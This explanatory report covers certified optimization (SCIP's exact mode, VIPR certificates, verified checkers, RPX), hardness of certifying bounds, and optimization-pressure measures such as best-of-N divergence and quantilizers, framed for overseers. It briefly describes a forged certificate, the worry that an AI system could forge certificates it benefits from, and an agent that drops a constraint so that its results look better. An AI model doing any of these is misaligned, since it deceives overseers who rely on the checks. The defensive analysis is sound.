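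### What SCIP 10.0 offers and what it costs

Hojny and colleagues point out that floating-point solvers cannot produce certificates that others can verify independently, so users who want one need an exact solver. In SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, one setting turns on exact arithmetic and another makes the solver write a VIPR file. The exact mode handles only linear problems. It saves time by doing much of its work in floating-point arithmetic with cautious rounding, which makes its bounds slightly loose but never wrong.

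VIPR cannot yet express presolve, the reformulation step at the start of a run, so SCIP's proof of the dual bound applies only to the reformulated problem. SCIP does let a checker confirm the final solution against the original problem. A separate method can certify presolve for problems whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose data are whole numbers. In other cases, anyone relying on the bound has to trust that presolve did not remove a better solution.

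Solving exactly is slower. Hojny's team ran SCIP on a standard set of benchmark problems, three times each, with a limit of two hours. The exact mode solved 161 runs to optimality and the default mode solved 342. On runs that at least one mode solved, the exact mode took about 11 times as long as the default. Exact arithmetic accounts for only part of the slowdown, because the exact mode also lacks many of the usual features. It took about three to four times as long as a floating-point version without those features.

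Writing and checking the certificate add less overhead. In *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, Eifler and Gleixner (2023) measured this overhead on 49 benchmark problems that an earlier exact version of SCIP could solve within two hours.

| Stage | Without certificate | With certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | 621.5 s | 914.4 s |
| Filling in exact multipliers | – | 25.7 s |
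| Checking | – | 40.1 s |
| Total | 621.5 s | 980.2 s |

Most of the additional 58% is the solver's bookkeeping. Checking takes about 6% of the time needed to solve the problem without a certificate, so an overseer could check the result with far less computing power than the solver used. These averages leave out problems that the exact solver could not finish in two hours.

File size is a more serious obstacle. Cheung and colleagues capped each certificate at 10 GB in their 2017 experiments on 107 problems, and 17 runs reached the cap. For the 39 easier problems that the solver finished, the average file was 77 MB. Removing unnecessary lines with a program reduced this to 34 MB, and compression reduced it further to 10 MB. Checking took 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 48 seconds for solving.

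Trimming shrank one certificate file from 10 GB to 8 kB. The first relaxation had already given the best possible bound, and the solver searched the tree only to find a solution that matched it. The original file recorded that search, but the proof of the bound didn't need it. Someone who received only the trimmed file would see no record of the search.

### Who checks the checker

Solvers are too large for anyone to prove their code correct, but a user who has a certificate only needs to trust the checker, which is a small program. Two checkers are available for SCIP's certificates. One is an ordinary C++ program, and the other was formally proved correct by its developers in the proof assistant HOL4.

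Wood and colleagues showed why the second checker is useful by forging a certificate that the C++ checker accepted as of July 2024. The problem was to maximize x₁ + x₂ where both variables are 0 or 1, so the optimum is 2, but the forged certificate gave the optimum as 1. VIPR allows a line in a certificate to cite a known solution as its reason, and the forged one cited (0, 1), which has value 1, as proof that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. That solution proves only that the optimum is at least 1.

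Wood's team thinks it unlikely that an established solver would write such a file. That eases the concern about accidents, but an overseer may also have to consider an AI system that writes the certificate itself and gains from having it accepted. The checker then has to withstand deliberate forgery, so testing it only on certificates written in good faith is not enough.

Their own checker turns a certificate into a large logical formula and has a general-purpose logic program evaluate it. They proved, with computer assistance, that the formula is true exactly when the certificate is valid. The checker rejected the forgeries and accepted all 106 genuine certificates from the 2017 experiments. Although it spread the work over several machines, it was slower than the C++ checker, averaging 104 seconds against 42 on the easier problems and 83 against 19 on the numerically difficult ones. The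 proof covers the logic of the translation but not the roughly 4,500 lines of C++ that carry it out.

A verified checker can be fast. *PBLean* (2026) compares two verified checkers for a related kind of proof, about problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. On a test problem about a network of 101 points, the checker built with HOL4 finished in under a second, while the PBLean checker, which works inside the proof assistant Lean, took about 200 seconds.

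### A tour of 85,900 cities

Certificates are most useful when repeating the computation is impractical. The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. In one instance, the cities are 85,900 points from a chip design problem at Bell Laboratories. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* gives the length of the shortest tour as 142,382,641 units. A research team solved this instance in 2005 and 2006 with the Concorde program, using about 136 years of processor time.

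Anyone can add up the length of the tour, but the claim that no tour is shorter rested on that enormous run. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) therefore presents a certificate. *Concorde TSP Verification Code* (University of Waterloo, 2007) provides the checker, a program that reads the list of cities and a proof file. Unlike VIPR, this certificate is specific to the traveling salesman problem, and its checker has to work through the search tree itself.

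### Whether the model is the right one

All these certificates start from the problem as written. Language models increasingly write optimization problems from plain-English descriptions, and agents rewrite existing problems to make them easier to solve. If an agent leaves out a constraint by mistake, a VIPR certificate for the new problem would still be valid, and the agent may appear to have done well because the new problem solves faster and its optimum looks better.

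*RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for this step. The checker takes the original problem, the rewritten one and a certificate. It accepts the rewrite only if the certificate proves that every feasible solution of either problem converts into a feasible solution of the other that is at least as good. The two problems then have the same optimal value, even if they use different variables. In one case, an agent merged shipments with the same origin and cut the number of variables from 2,550 to 850. The certificate had to prove that the separate shipments to each destination could always be recovered from the merged ones.

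Bai's team tested RPX on AI-written reformulations of 240 standard benchmark problems, the largest of which has 27.3 million nonzero coefficients. RPX certified all 240 in a median of 0.3 seconds and a maximum of 58 seconds, not counting the time needed to produce the certificates. The largest certificate took up 1.06 GB. RPX also rejected all 12,544 certificates that the team had deliberately made invalid. Nobody has formally verified the checker's code.

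RPX can show that an agent preserved the problem it received, but Bai and colleagues state that checking whether that problem matches a description in ordinary language requires separate validation. If an agent had dropped the calorie limit when rewriting Dantzig's diet problem, no valid certificate could have connected the two versions. But the original had no limit on salt, so a faithful rewrite would have had none either, and RPX could have certified it as correct.

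## Approximation ratios and the limits on computing good bounds

A checker can confirm a proven upper bound, but someone must first find a bound tight enough to be useful. For some problems, theorists have proved exactly how good a bound an efficient algorithm can guarantee, where "efficient" means that running time grows at most polynomially with problem size. For others, good solutions are easy to find, but nobody knows an efficient way to prove that they are good.

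### A guarantee for every instance

An approximation ratio guarantees how close an algorithm's result will be to the optimum, and it is proved in advance for all instances of a problem. The gap a solver reports comes from one run and holds only for that run's instance.

The vertex cover problem shows the difference. It asks for the smallest set of vertices (points) in a network that includes at least one end of every edge (link). Because this is a minimization problem, any cover an algorithm finds gives an upper bound on the optimum, and a proof has to supply a lower bound rather than an upper bound.

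A simple algorithm for vertex cover picks an edge with neither end in the cover, adds both ends, and repeats until no such edge is left. The picked edges form a matching, meaning no two share a vertex, so every cover must contain a different vertex for each of them. If the algorithm picks k edges, it returns a cover of 2k vertices and proves that at least k are needed. Its cover is therefore at most twice the smallest possible size on any network, which gives it an approximation ratio of 2.

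On a 5-cycle (five vertices joined in a ring), the algorithm picks two edges, returns a cover of 4 vertices, and proves that at least 2 are needed. The optimum is 3. By Gurobi's formula the gap is (4 − 2) / 4 = 50%, although the cover is only one vertex too large. Adding up the constraints for all five edges gives a better bound. Each vertex belongs to two edges, so twice the number of chosen vertices must be at least 5. The cover therefore needs at least 2.5 vertices, which rounds up to 3.

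The matching algorithm always returns 2k vertices and proves that at least k are needed, so the gap it reports is always 50%. On a triangle it returns two vertices, which is optimal. On a network with a single edge it also returns two vertices, when one would do. The lower bound is 1 in both cases. The ratio guarantees that a cover is at most twice the optimal size, but it can't distinguish an optimal cover from one twice as large as necessary. A solver that works on the individual instance can easily distinguish these two cases.

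### The integrality gap

The linear relaxation of vertex cover gives each vertex a value between 0 and 1 and requires the values at the two ends of every edge to add up to at least 1. Setting every value to one-half always meets these constraints, so the relaxation's lower bound is never more than half the number of vertices.

In a complete graph, every vertex has an edge to every other, so a cover can leave out only one vertex. If it left out two, the edge between them would have no end in the cover. With 100 vertices the optimum is therefore 99, but the relaxation's optimum is 50, so the true optimum is 1.98 times as high. With n vertices the ratio is 2 − 2/n, which approaches 2 as n grows. The ratio never exceeds 2 on any graph, because choosing every vertex whose value in the relaxation is at least one-half yields a cover and at most doubles the total. The relaxation's integrality gap,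 which is the worst such ratio over all instances, is therefore 2.

A solver that found a minimum cover of the 100-vertex complete graph, but had only this relaxation to compare it with, would report a gap of 49%. The gap comes from the relaxation and not from any difficulty in the instance, since a one-sentence argument proves that 99 vertices are necessary. A tighter relaxation can have a smaller integrality gap, which raises the question of whether any efficient method, including a tighter relaxation, could guarantee a factor below 2 on every graph.

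### Ratios that no efficient algorithm can beat

MAX-3SAT was one of the first problems for which theorists found the exact limit. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three different variables or their negations with "or", such as "x or not-y or z". The goal is to set the variables to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. If we set each variable by a coin toss, a clause fails only when all three of its parts are false, which happens with probability 1/8. A random assignment therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, even when clauses share variables. Some assignment must do at least as well as the average, and a standard technique finds one by fixing the variables one at a time.

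In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that no efficient algorithm can achieve a better ratio than this unless P equals NP, which few researchers believe. He showed that, for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses. An efficient algorithm with a better ratio could make that distinction.

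The theorem limits how tight an efficiently computed ceiling can be, as well as how good a solution can be. The number of clauses, m, is always a ceiling on the optimum. Since the optimum is at least 7m/8, this ceiling is at most 8/7 of the optimum. Together with an assignment that satisfies 7/8 of the clauses, it gives a gap of at most 1/7, or about 14%, without any search. No efficient method can guarantee a smaller gap on all formulas unless P = NP.

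For many other problems, the exact limit long depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, where choosing a value for one variable in a pair leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to tell games in which almost all the constraints can hold together from games in which hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls it an iconic question of the field. As Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains, the conjecture implies that a whole range of problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a semidefinite relaxation allows. (A semidefinite relaxation replaces the yes-or-no variables with vectors.)

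The conjecture is now a theorem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a proof by an unreleased model, along with a version that the proof checker Lean had accepted. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had understood the proof yet. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of these results, also lists direct proofs of the main applications, so these no longer depend on the conjecture. One shows that approximating vertex cover within any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no efficient algorithm for all graphs can guarantee a much better approximation than the simple matching algorithm.

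The catalogue lists a similar result for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Michel Goemans and David Williamson reached a ratio of about 0.878 in the 1990s, and doing better by any fixed amount is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true. They obtained their ratio by comparing the cut with a ceiling that their algorithm computes from a semidefinite relaxation. On every graph, the average cut over the algorithm's random choices is at least 0.878 times this ceiling, which the user can see. A cut of that size has a reported gap of at most 14%. When a proof works like this, the ratio limits in advance the gap that a user will measure later.

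### Short certificates and NP versus coNP

The limits so far concern how quickly an algorithm can find a bound. Some instances may also have no short proof of a bound, so even a long search might not produce a proof that an overseer could check.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Is there a packing worth at least 20?" belongs to NP, because a packing worth at least 20 is the certificate. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is every packing worth at most 20?" belongs to coNP, because a packing worth more than 20 certifies a "no", but there is no obvious short certificate for a "yes". If NP = coNP, then every "yes" to such a question also has a short certificate.

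If every instance of every mixed-integer program had a short certificate of optimality, NP would equal coNP. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any formula with m clauses of three parts each that no assignment satisfies completely.
2. Treat it as a MAX-3SAT problem, whose optimum is then at most m − 1.
3. A short certificate of optimality for this problem would include a short proof that no assignment satisfies all m clauses.
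4. So every unsatisfiable formula of this kind would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. Every question in coNP translates efficiently into the question of whether such a formula is unsatisfiable, so all of coNP would lie in NP, and the two classes would be equal.

MAX-3SAT is easy to write as a mixed-integer program, so the argument applies to solvers. It also applies to every certificate format with a fast checker, including those not yet invented. It does not apply to linear programs, because strong duality guarantees that some set of multipliers proves the exact optimum.

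Approximate certificates run into the same problem. Suppose every MAX-3SAT instance had a short proof of some ceiling within a fixed factor smaller than 8/7 of its optimum. Håstad's construction turns any unsatisfiable formula into one with m clauses whose optimum is at most slightly above 7m/8. The ceiling for the new formula would then be below m, so its short proof would show that the original formula was unsatisfiable, and NP would again equal coNP. If NP and coNP differ, the trivial ceiling of m is therefore the best that short certificates can guarantee for all formulas.

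Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, but the question is still open. If they are right, some instances lack short certificates, but such instances may still be rare in practice. Cheung's group obtained certificates of manageable size for dozens of benchmark problems.

A result from October 2026 comes close to this question without settling it. The exponential-time hypothesis held that solving formulas with three-part clauses takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the field, reports that OpenAI has proved the hypothesis false. For clauses of any fixed length, the new algorithm counts the satisfying assignments in a time that is polynomial in the size of the formula apart from a factor of

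2^O(n log log n / √log n).

This grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial. A complete record of a run that counts zero solutions is a proof of unsatisfiability, so proofs of less than exponential length always exist. But they aren't useful for real problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

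### A faster relaxation leaves the whole numbers hard

Solvers compute most of their bounds from linear relaxations, so progress on linear programming might seem to make good bounds easier to get. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the two big open problems in optimization, as Huiberts calls them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, ranks the discovery of a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming among the major advances on the subject. Researchers have known since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method in the 1970s that linear programs can be solved in weakly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits in the data as well as with the number of variables and constraints. In a strongly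 polynomial algorithm, the number of operations does not depend on the number of digits.

The other result concerns Dantzig's simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-sided shape. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a reasonably short path always connects any two corners. OpenAI's disproof means that a simplex method restricted to exact corners cannot run in polynomial time on every problem. Huiberts considers the practical effect small, because real simplex programs perturb the data and use other tricks that take them off the exact corners, and the smallest counterexample has a dimension of around 10^(10^19).

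Neither result makes mixed-integer programs easy. Polynomial-time algorithms for the relaxation already existed, and solving the relaxation isn't the hard part. In Jeroslow's example with 101 variables, a solver that branches on single variables has to process more than two quadrillion subproblems, even if each relaxation takes a nanosecond. A faster algorithm also computes the same bound, so the relaxation's lower bound for the complete graph with 100 vertices is still 50.

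### Good solutions without good ceilings

Hardness theorems such as Håstad's concern the hardest instances, which may be rare. Researchers study typical instances by drawing them at random. On these random instances, finding a good solution and proving a good ceiling can differ greatly in difficulty.

Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, distinguish optimization from certification. An optimization algorithm must return a solution with a high value, while a certification algorithm must return an upper bound on the optimal value that holds for every input, including inputs that almost never occur.

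Random MAX-3SAT is an example of a problem for which good bounds are hard to compute. If a random formula has many more clauses than variables, the best assignment satisfies very close to 7/8 of the clauses, so setting the variables by coin toss is already nearly optimal. But proving that no assignment satisfies every clause appears to be hard unless a formula with n variables has far more than n^1.5 clauses, which is a million for 10,000 variables. Below that level, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to prove a better upper bound than the total number of clauses. A nearly optimal assignment then has a reported gap of 14%, the same as an assignment that satisfies 7/8 of the clauses in a formula that can be satisfied completely.

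The main example is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem, which comes from a 1975 model of disordered magnets. Imagine n people who have to split into two groups, with a random score W_ij for each pair, positive if the two belong together and negative if they should be apart. Each person i gets a sign x_i, either +1 or −1, according to their group. The aim is to maximize

(1/n) × the sum of W_ij x_i x_j over all i and j.

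The scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n (2/n for the diagonal entries, which hardly matter). With this scaling, the optimum approaches about 1.526 as n grows. The physicist Giorgio Parisi derived this value in 1979, and mathematicians later proved it.

We can get a ceiling by dropping the requirement that each x_i be +1 or −1 and requiring only that their squares add up to n. The optimum of this relaxed problem is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix W, which is easy to compute but can be higher than the true optimum. For example, suppose three people all want to be apart from one another, so every pair has a score of −1. Two of them must share a group, so the best possible value is 2/3. The largest eigenvalue is 1, but reaching it would require three signs that add up to zero, which is impossible.

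For large random matrices the largest eigenvalue is about 2. Searching does much better than this ceiling would suggest. Simply taking the signs of the corresponding eigenvector gives a value of 4/π, or about 1.273. Andrea Montanari's more sophisticated algorithm gets as close to the optimum as the user likes in polynomial time, assuming a conjecture from physics that most experts believe. Even so, a perfect solution has a reported gap of

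(2 − 1.526) / 1.526 ≈ 31%.

The cruder eigenvector solution has a gap of 57%. About a third of that gap is true shortfall from the optimum, and the rest is due to the looseness of the upper bound. The optimal solution's gap is due entirely to the loose bound.

If the matrix really is random, the optimum is 1.526, so a solution with that value must be nearly optimal. Some upper bounds on the average optimum even have short proofs. An exercise in *Average-case complexity in statistical inference*, teaching notes by Kireeva and Bandeira (2025), leads to the result that the average optimum over random matrices is at most 2√(2/π), or about 1.596, well below 2. But a bound on the average does not certify a bound for a particular matrix. A matrix from somebody the overseer doesn't trust might have a much better solution that is very hard to find.

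### What the hardness claim rests on

Bandeira and colleagues argue that no efficient algorithm can prove a ceiling below 2 on typical random matrices. Their argument supposes that somebody can construct matrices that look random but contain a hidden choice of signs with a value of almost 2. A certification algorithm must never return a false ceiling, so on these matrices it has to return almost 2 or more. If an efficient certification algorithm usually returned a clearly lower number on truly random matrices, its output would be an efficient way to detect which matrices contain a hidden solution.

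Bandeira's group hides the solution by rotating the directions that belong to the largest eigenvalues until they line up with a random choice of signs. This leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Adding a strong signal to a random matrix would instead raise the largest eigenvalue from 2 to about 2.5, which anyone can compute. The group then shows that finding the hidden signs is at least as hard as a known detection problem, the negatively spiked Wishart model, where the task is to decide whether some hidden choice of signs is nearly perpendicular to every vector in a random set.

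Nobody has proved that this detection problem is hard. The evidence comes from the low-degree method, which uses simple polynomials as a stand-in for all efficient algorithms. For a distribution P with a hidden signal and a distribution Q without one, the low-degree advantage is the largest value of

(average of f under P − average of f under Q) / (standard deviation of f under Q)

over all polynomials f of degree at most D in the data. If the advantage stays small as the problem grows, the method predicts that no efficient algorithm can tell P from Q. For the Wishart problem it does stay small.

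In 2018 Samuel Hopkins turned this rule of thumb into a general conjecture. It required Q to be uniformly random, P to stay the same when the vertices or rows are relabeled, and a detector to keep working under a little added random noise. The noise was meant to exclude algebraic methods such as Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, which usually fails when a few equations are wrong.

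Researchers have since refuted the conjecture twice. In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (May 2025), Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues used error-correcting codes to build distributions whose advantage is exactly zero up to a very high degree. The conjecture predicted that distinguishing these distributions from random data would take close to exponential time, but for graph data it takes only n^O(log n) time. They also found a version for rectangular tables of data, the form the Wishart problem takes, that an algorithm can detect in polynomial time.

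That left open the polynomial-time version of the conjecture for graphs. Mao (2026) refuted it in July 2026, with help from OpenAI's models, in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. Mao gives each vertex a secret vector, and a secret rule determines from two vertices' vectors whether an edge connects them. Any small set of edges then looks exactly like independent coin tosses, so the low-degree advantage is zero. But a larger table computed from the graph contains linear dependencies that survive a small amount of noise, and Gaussian elimination finds them in time proportional to the size of the graph. The construction also works for normally distributed data.

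These refutations do not provide a better ceiling for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem. The counterexamples depend on algebraic structure deliberately built into them, and the Wishart problem shows no sign of such structure. Buhai and colleagues think a vanishing advantage may still count as evidence of hardness. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that an efficient algorithm can detect despite noise, though nobody has found a natural condition that does this. The hardness claim now depends on a judgment about this particular problem rather than on a general rule.

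Other evidence doesn't depend on the conjecture. The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a series of semidefinite relaxations, numbered by degree, that includes many of the strongest known methods for proving ceilings. A higher degree gives a ceiling at least as good but takes more computing time. Andrea Montanari and Subhabrata Sen proved that degree 2 almost never gives a ceiling below 2 on large random matrices. *A Tight Degree 4 Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Kunisky and Bandeira, 2019) proved the same for degree 4, as another group did independently. In 2020 Mrinalkanti Ghosh and colleagues extended the result to degrees that grow with n, which covers every relaxation in the hierarchy that runs in polynomial time.

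These are theorems, so the refutations of the low-degree conjecture don't affect them. But they apply only to sum-of-squares relaxations, and the hierarchy can't reproduce some efficient methods, such as Gaussian elimination. An efficiently computable upper bound below 2 is therefore still possible, but nobody seems to have published one.

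## Ways to measure optimization pressure

When nobody can prove a tight ceiling, as in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem, an overseer might prefer a measure of optimization pressure that doesn't need one. There are four main measures, and each needs different information:

- Search effort is the computation spent on producing an output, such as processor time, nodes of a search tree or samples drawn. It requires a record of the work but no knowledge of the objective.
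- Closeness to the optimum is the true shortfall, or an upper limit on it such as the distance between a solver's two bounds. It requires the output's value and either the optimum or a proven ceiling.
- Selection strength is how rare an output at least this good would be under a default distribution, which describes what would happen without optimization. It requires that distribution and a ranking of outputs from worst to best.
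- Divergence from the default is how far the system's whole distribution of outputs departs from the default one. It requires both distributions but not the objective.

### Selection strength in bits

The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved:

selection strength = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good).

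Halving the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved adds one bit to the measured optimization. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because these shares quickly become tiny. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to match a play by Shakespeare.

The four-item knapsack has ten feasible sets, counting the empty one. Their values are 20, 17, 16, 13, 13, 10, 10, 7, 3 and 0. A and C together are worth 20, which no other set matches, so that packing scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A and D together are worth 16, and three of the ten sets are worth at least that much, so that packing scores log₂ (10/3), or 1.7 bits. No packing can score more than 3.3 bits here, so a low score may only mean that the problem is small.

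If some outcomes are more likely than others, the measure uses the probability of doing at least as well under the default distribution, instead of the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Yudkowsky interprets the result as how surprising the outcome would be if there had been no optimizer. But a score of a few bits is not very surprising. When there are many possible outputs and no ties, a single draw from the default distribution scores 1.44 bits on average, and about one draw in a thousand scores 10 bits or more.

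Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the formula leaves out the number of trials. Yudkowsky treats effort as separate and dependent on the searcher, since one kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds immediately. A later comment on the essay uses "power" for the result and "effort" or "pressure" for the work, so two people discussing optimization pressure may mean different quantities.

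### The divergence of best-of-N

Language models make it easier to choose a default distribution, because developers can sample from a model before they optimize its outputs. Best-of-N draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its default is a single draw. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution P from a default P₀ is

KL(P ‖ P₀) = the average of ln (P(y) / P₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from P.

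The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For best-of-N, the divergence follows in four steps:

1. Give each output a position v between 0 and 1, equal to the share of default outputs that score lower. If there are no ties and no single output is at all likely, default draws are spread evenly over these positions, with a density of 1.
2. The best of N draws has a position of at most v only if all N draws do, which has probability vᴺ. Its density is therefore N vᴺ⁻¹.
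3. The divergence is the average of ln (N vᴺ⁻¹), which equals ln N + (N − 1) × (the average of ln v).
4. With the density from step 2, the average of ln v is −1/N. This gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.91 nats for N = 1,000. Drawing about 60 times as many samples roughly triples the divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound for a model with finitely many outputs. Researchers had treated it as exact for years. An output with a noticeable default probability covers an interval of positions, and merging those positions can lower the divergence but never raise it. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N can at most make the good one certain, so the divergence never exceeds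 ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

The same happens in the knapsack if the default picks each of the ten feasible sets equally often. For best-of-16, the exact divergence is 1.73 nats, close to the formula's 1.84. For best-of-1,000, it is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten equally likely outcomes, so the formula's 5.91 is far too high.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the formula's error. If no output has a default probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 16 and δ = one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is accurate for long answers from a language model, since each one usually has a very small probability. It is less accurate for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model keeps giving the same answer and the formula was already loose at about 20 samples.

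An upper bound on the divergence may be all an overseer needs. An overseer who has an accurate record of N and knows that every sample came from the default model has a proven upper bound without seeing the outputs or their scores.

A limit on divergence also limits how much the average score can rise. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a standard inequality to show that, when scores lie between 0 and R, the average can exceed the default average by at most

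R × √(KL/2).

The rise can never exceed R, so this limit is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats. By the best-of-N formula, that happens at N = 20.

Because KL divergence is an average, it can also hide rare extremes. Suppose a system behaves like its default 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time takes one particular action that the default takes once in a billion times. Its divergence from the default is only 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2, but it takes the rare action about ten million times as often. A small divergence therefore doesn't rule out a large increase in the probability of a catastrophic action.

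### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's method limits this ratio directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes it as choosing at random from the top few percent of actions. A q-quantilizer starts with a default distribution over actions, such as those a human would be likely to choose. It ranks these actions by the proxy and then samples from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the default, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the default might take.

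The guarantee concerns a harm that the proxy leaves out. Let D(a) be the default probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the key step of the proof, which is the first one here:

1. The quantilizer chooses an action within the top fraction with probability D(a)/q and an action below it with probability zero. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left, which is at most D(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
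2. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most 1/q times the default's expected cost.

The proof doesn't require knowing what the harm is. Suppose items A and C react with each other in the knapsack and cause damage of 100, which the objective ignores. A default that picks each of the ten feasible sets equally often causes expected damage of 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 picks evenly among the three best sets and causes expected damage of 33.3, exactly the limit of 10/0.3. A maximizer always packs A and C, causing damage of 100.

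Taylor also proved that no other method improves on this trade-off. A strategy that takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the default would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. Among strategies within this limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy value because it gives as much probability as the limit allows to the action with the highest proxy value, then to the next highest, and so on.

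Best-of-N has a similar guarantee. It can return an output only if that output is among the N draws, and the probability of that is at most N times the output's default probability. Best-of-16 therefore multiplies the expected hidden harm by at most 16, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/16. KL divergence does not determine this worst-case guarantee, since the two methods have different divergences. Beirami and colleagues show that drawing until an output passes a threshold, which produces the same distribution as a quantilizer, has a divergence of ln(1/q). For q = 1/16 that is 2.77 nats, compared with at most 1.84 for best-of-16.

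If each output has probability q of passing a threshold, drawing until one passes takes 1/q draws on average. The divergence in this special case is ln(1/q). If draw M is the first to pass, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the divergence on average over many runs. An overseer with a record of the number of draws can therefore estimate the divergence without knowing q.

Carey shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how good the effects left out of the proxy can be. Suppose half the default's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The default looks harmless on average, but the top tenth of its actions by proxy value might all be harmful. If hidden benefits and harms are unlimited, only pure imitation of the default has any guarantee. In Carey's tests on three simulated control tasks and games, quantilizers did better than all-out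 optimizers on the true objective, but clearly beat imitation on only one.

MIRI also mentions the problem of repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes ten successive decisions with q = 0.1 may make some sequences of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as the default does, so the combined guarantee is almost useless. It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer into a trained model. A proponent of a related idea, risk-averse AIs, called this an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought. Repeated sampling avoids training, but it takes a lot of computation when q is small.

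Finally, a quantilizer is only as safe as its default distribution. An agent that only has to reach a minimum score can do so by handing its job to an unrestrained maximizer. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid this, but only if such a handover is very unlikely under the default distribution.

### Disputes over the default and the scale

Selection strength also depends on the default distribution. Suppose the default fills the knapsack by trying the four items in random order and packing each one that still fits. Good packings are then more common, so A and C scores 2.3 bits instead of 3.3, and A and D scores 0.7 instead of 1.7. If the default is the greedy heuristic, which always packs A and C, then that packing scores zero bits even though it is the optimum.

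*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott et al., 2023) defines the default distribution as what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. One commenter on the post called finding this distribution "the entire problem". The commenter imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. A taco is also easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and only a well-chosen default would reflect that.

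One answer in the same discussion uses a robot that tidies a room. If someone thinks the room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. Another reader found it odd that the figure depends on what an observer believes. The reply was that an experiment could replace the belief, by setting up the same messy room twice, putting the robot in only one, and comparing the results.

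Counting all outcomes equally still requires choosing a default. A further reply points out that anyone can lengthen the list with imaginary outcomes, such as countless ways for the laws of physics to break. If those rank as worse than what actually happens, everything looks highly optimized.

These experiments are fairly easy with language models, since developers can run a model with and without best-of-N. But the choice of model still matters, because if earlier training taught the model to exploit a flawed proxy, exploits will be common under the default and so score few bits, just as the optimal packing scores zero when the default is the greedy heuristic.

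The second dispute is about whether a measure should count how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes. Packing B and C, worth 17 together, scores 2.3 bits and would score the same if they were worth 19.9. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure that takes such differences into account, but a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, has no natural zero or unit. The measure therefore shouldn't change when someone adds a constant to every value. A solver's gap does change when a fixed bonus is added to the value of every possible knapsack.

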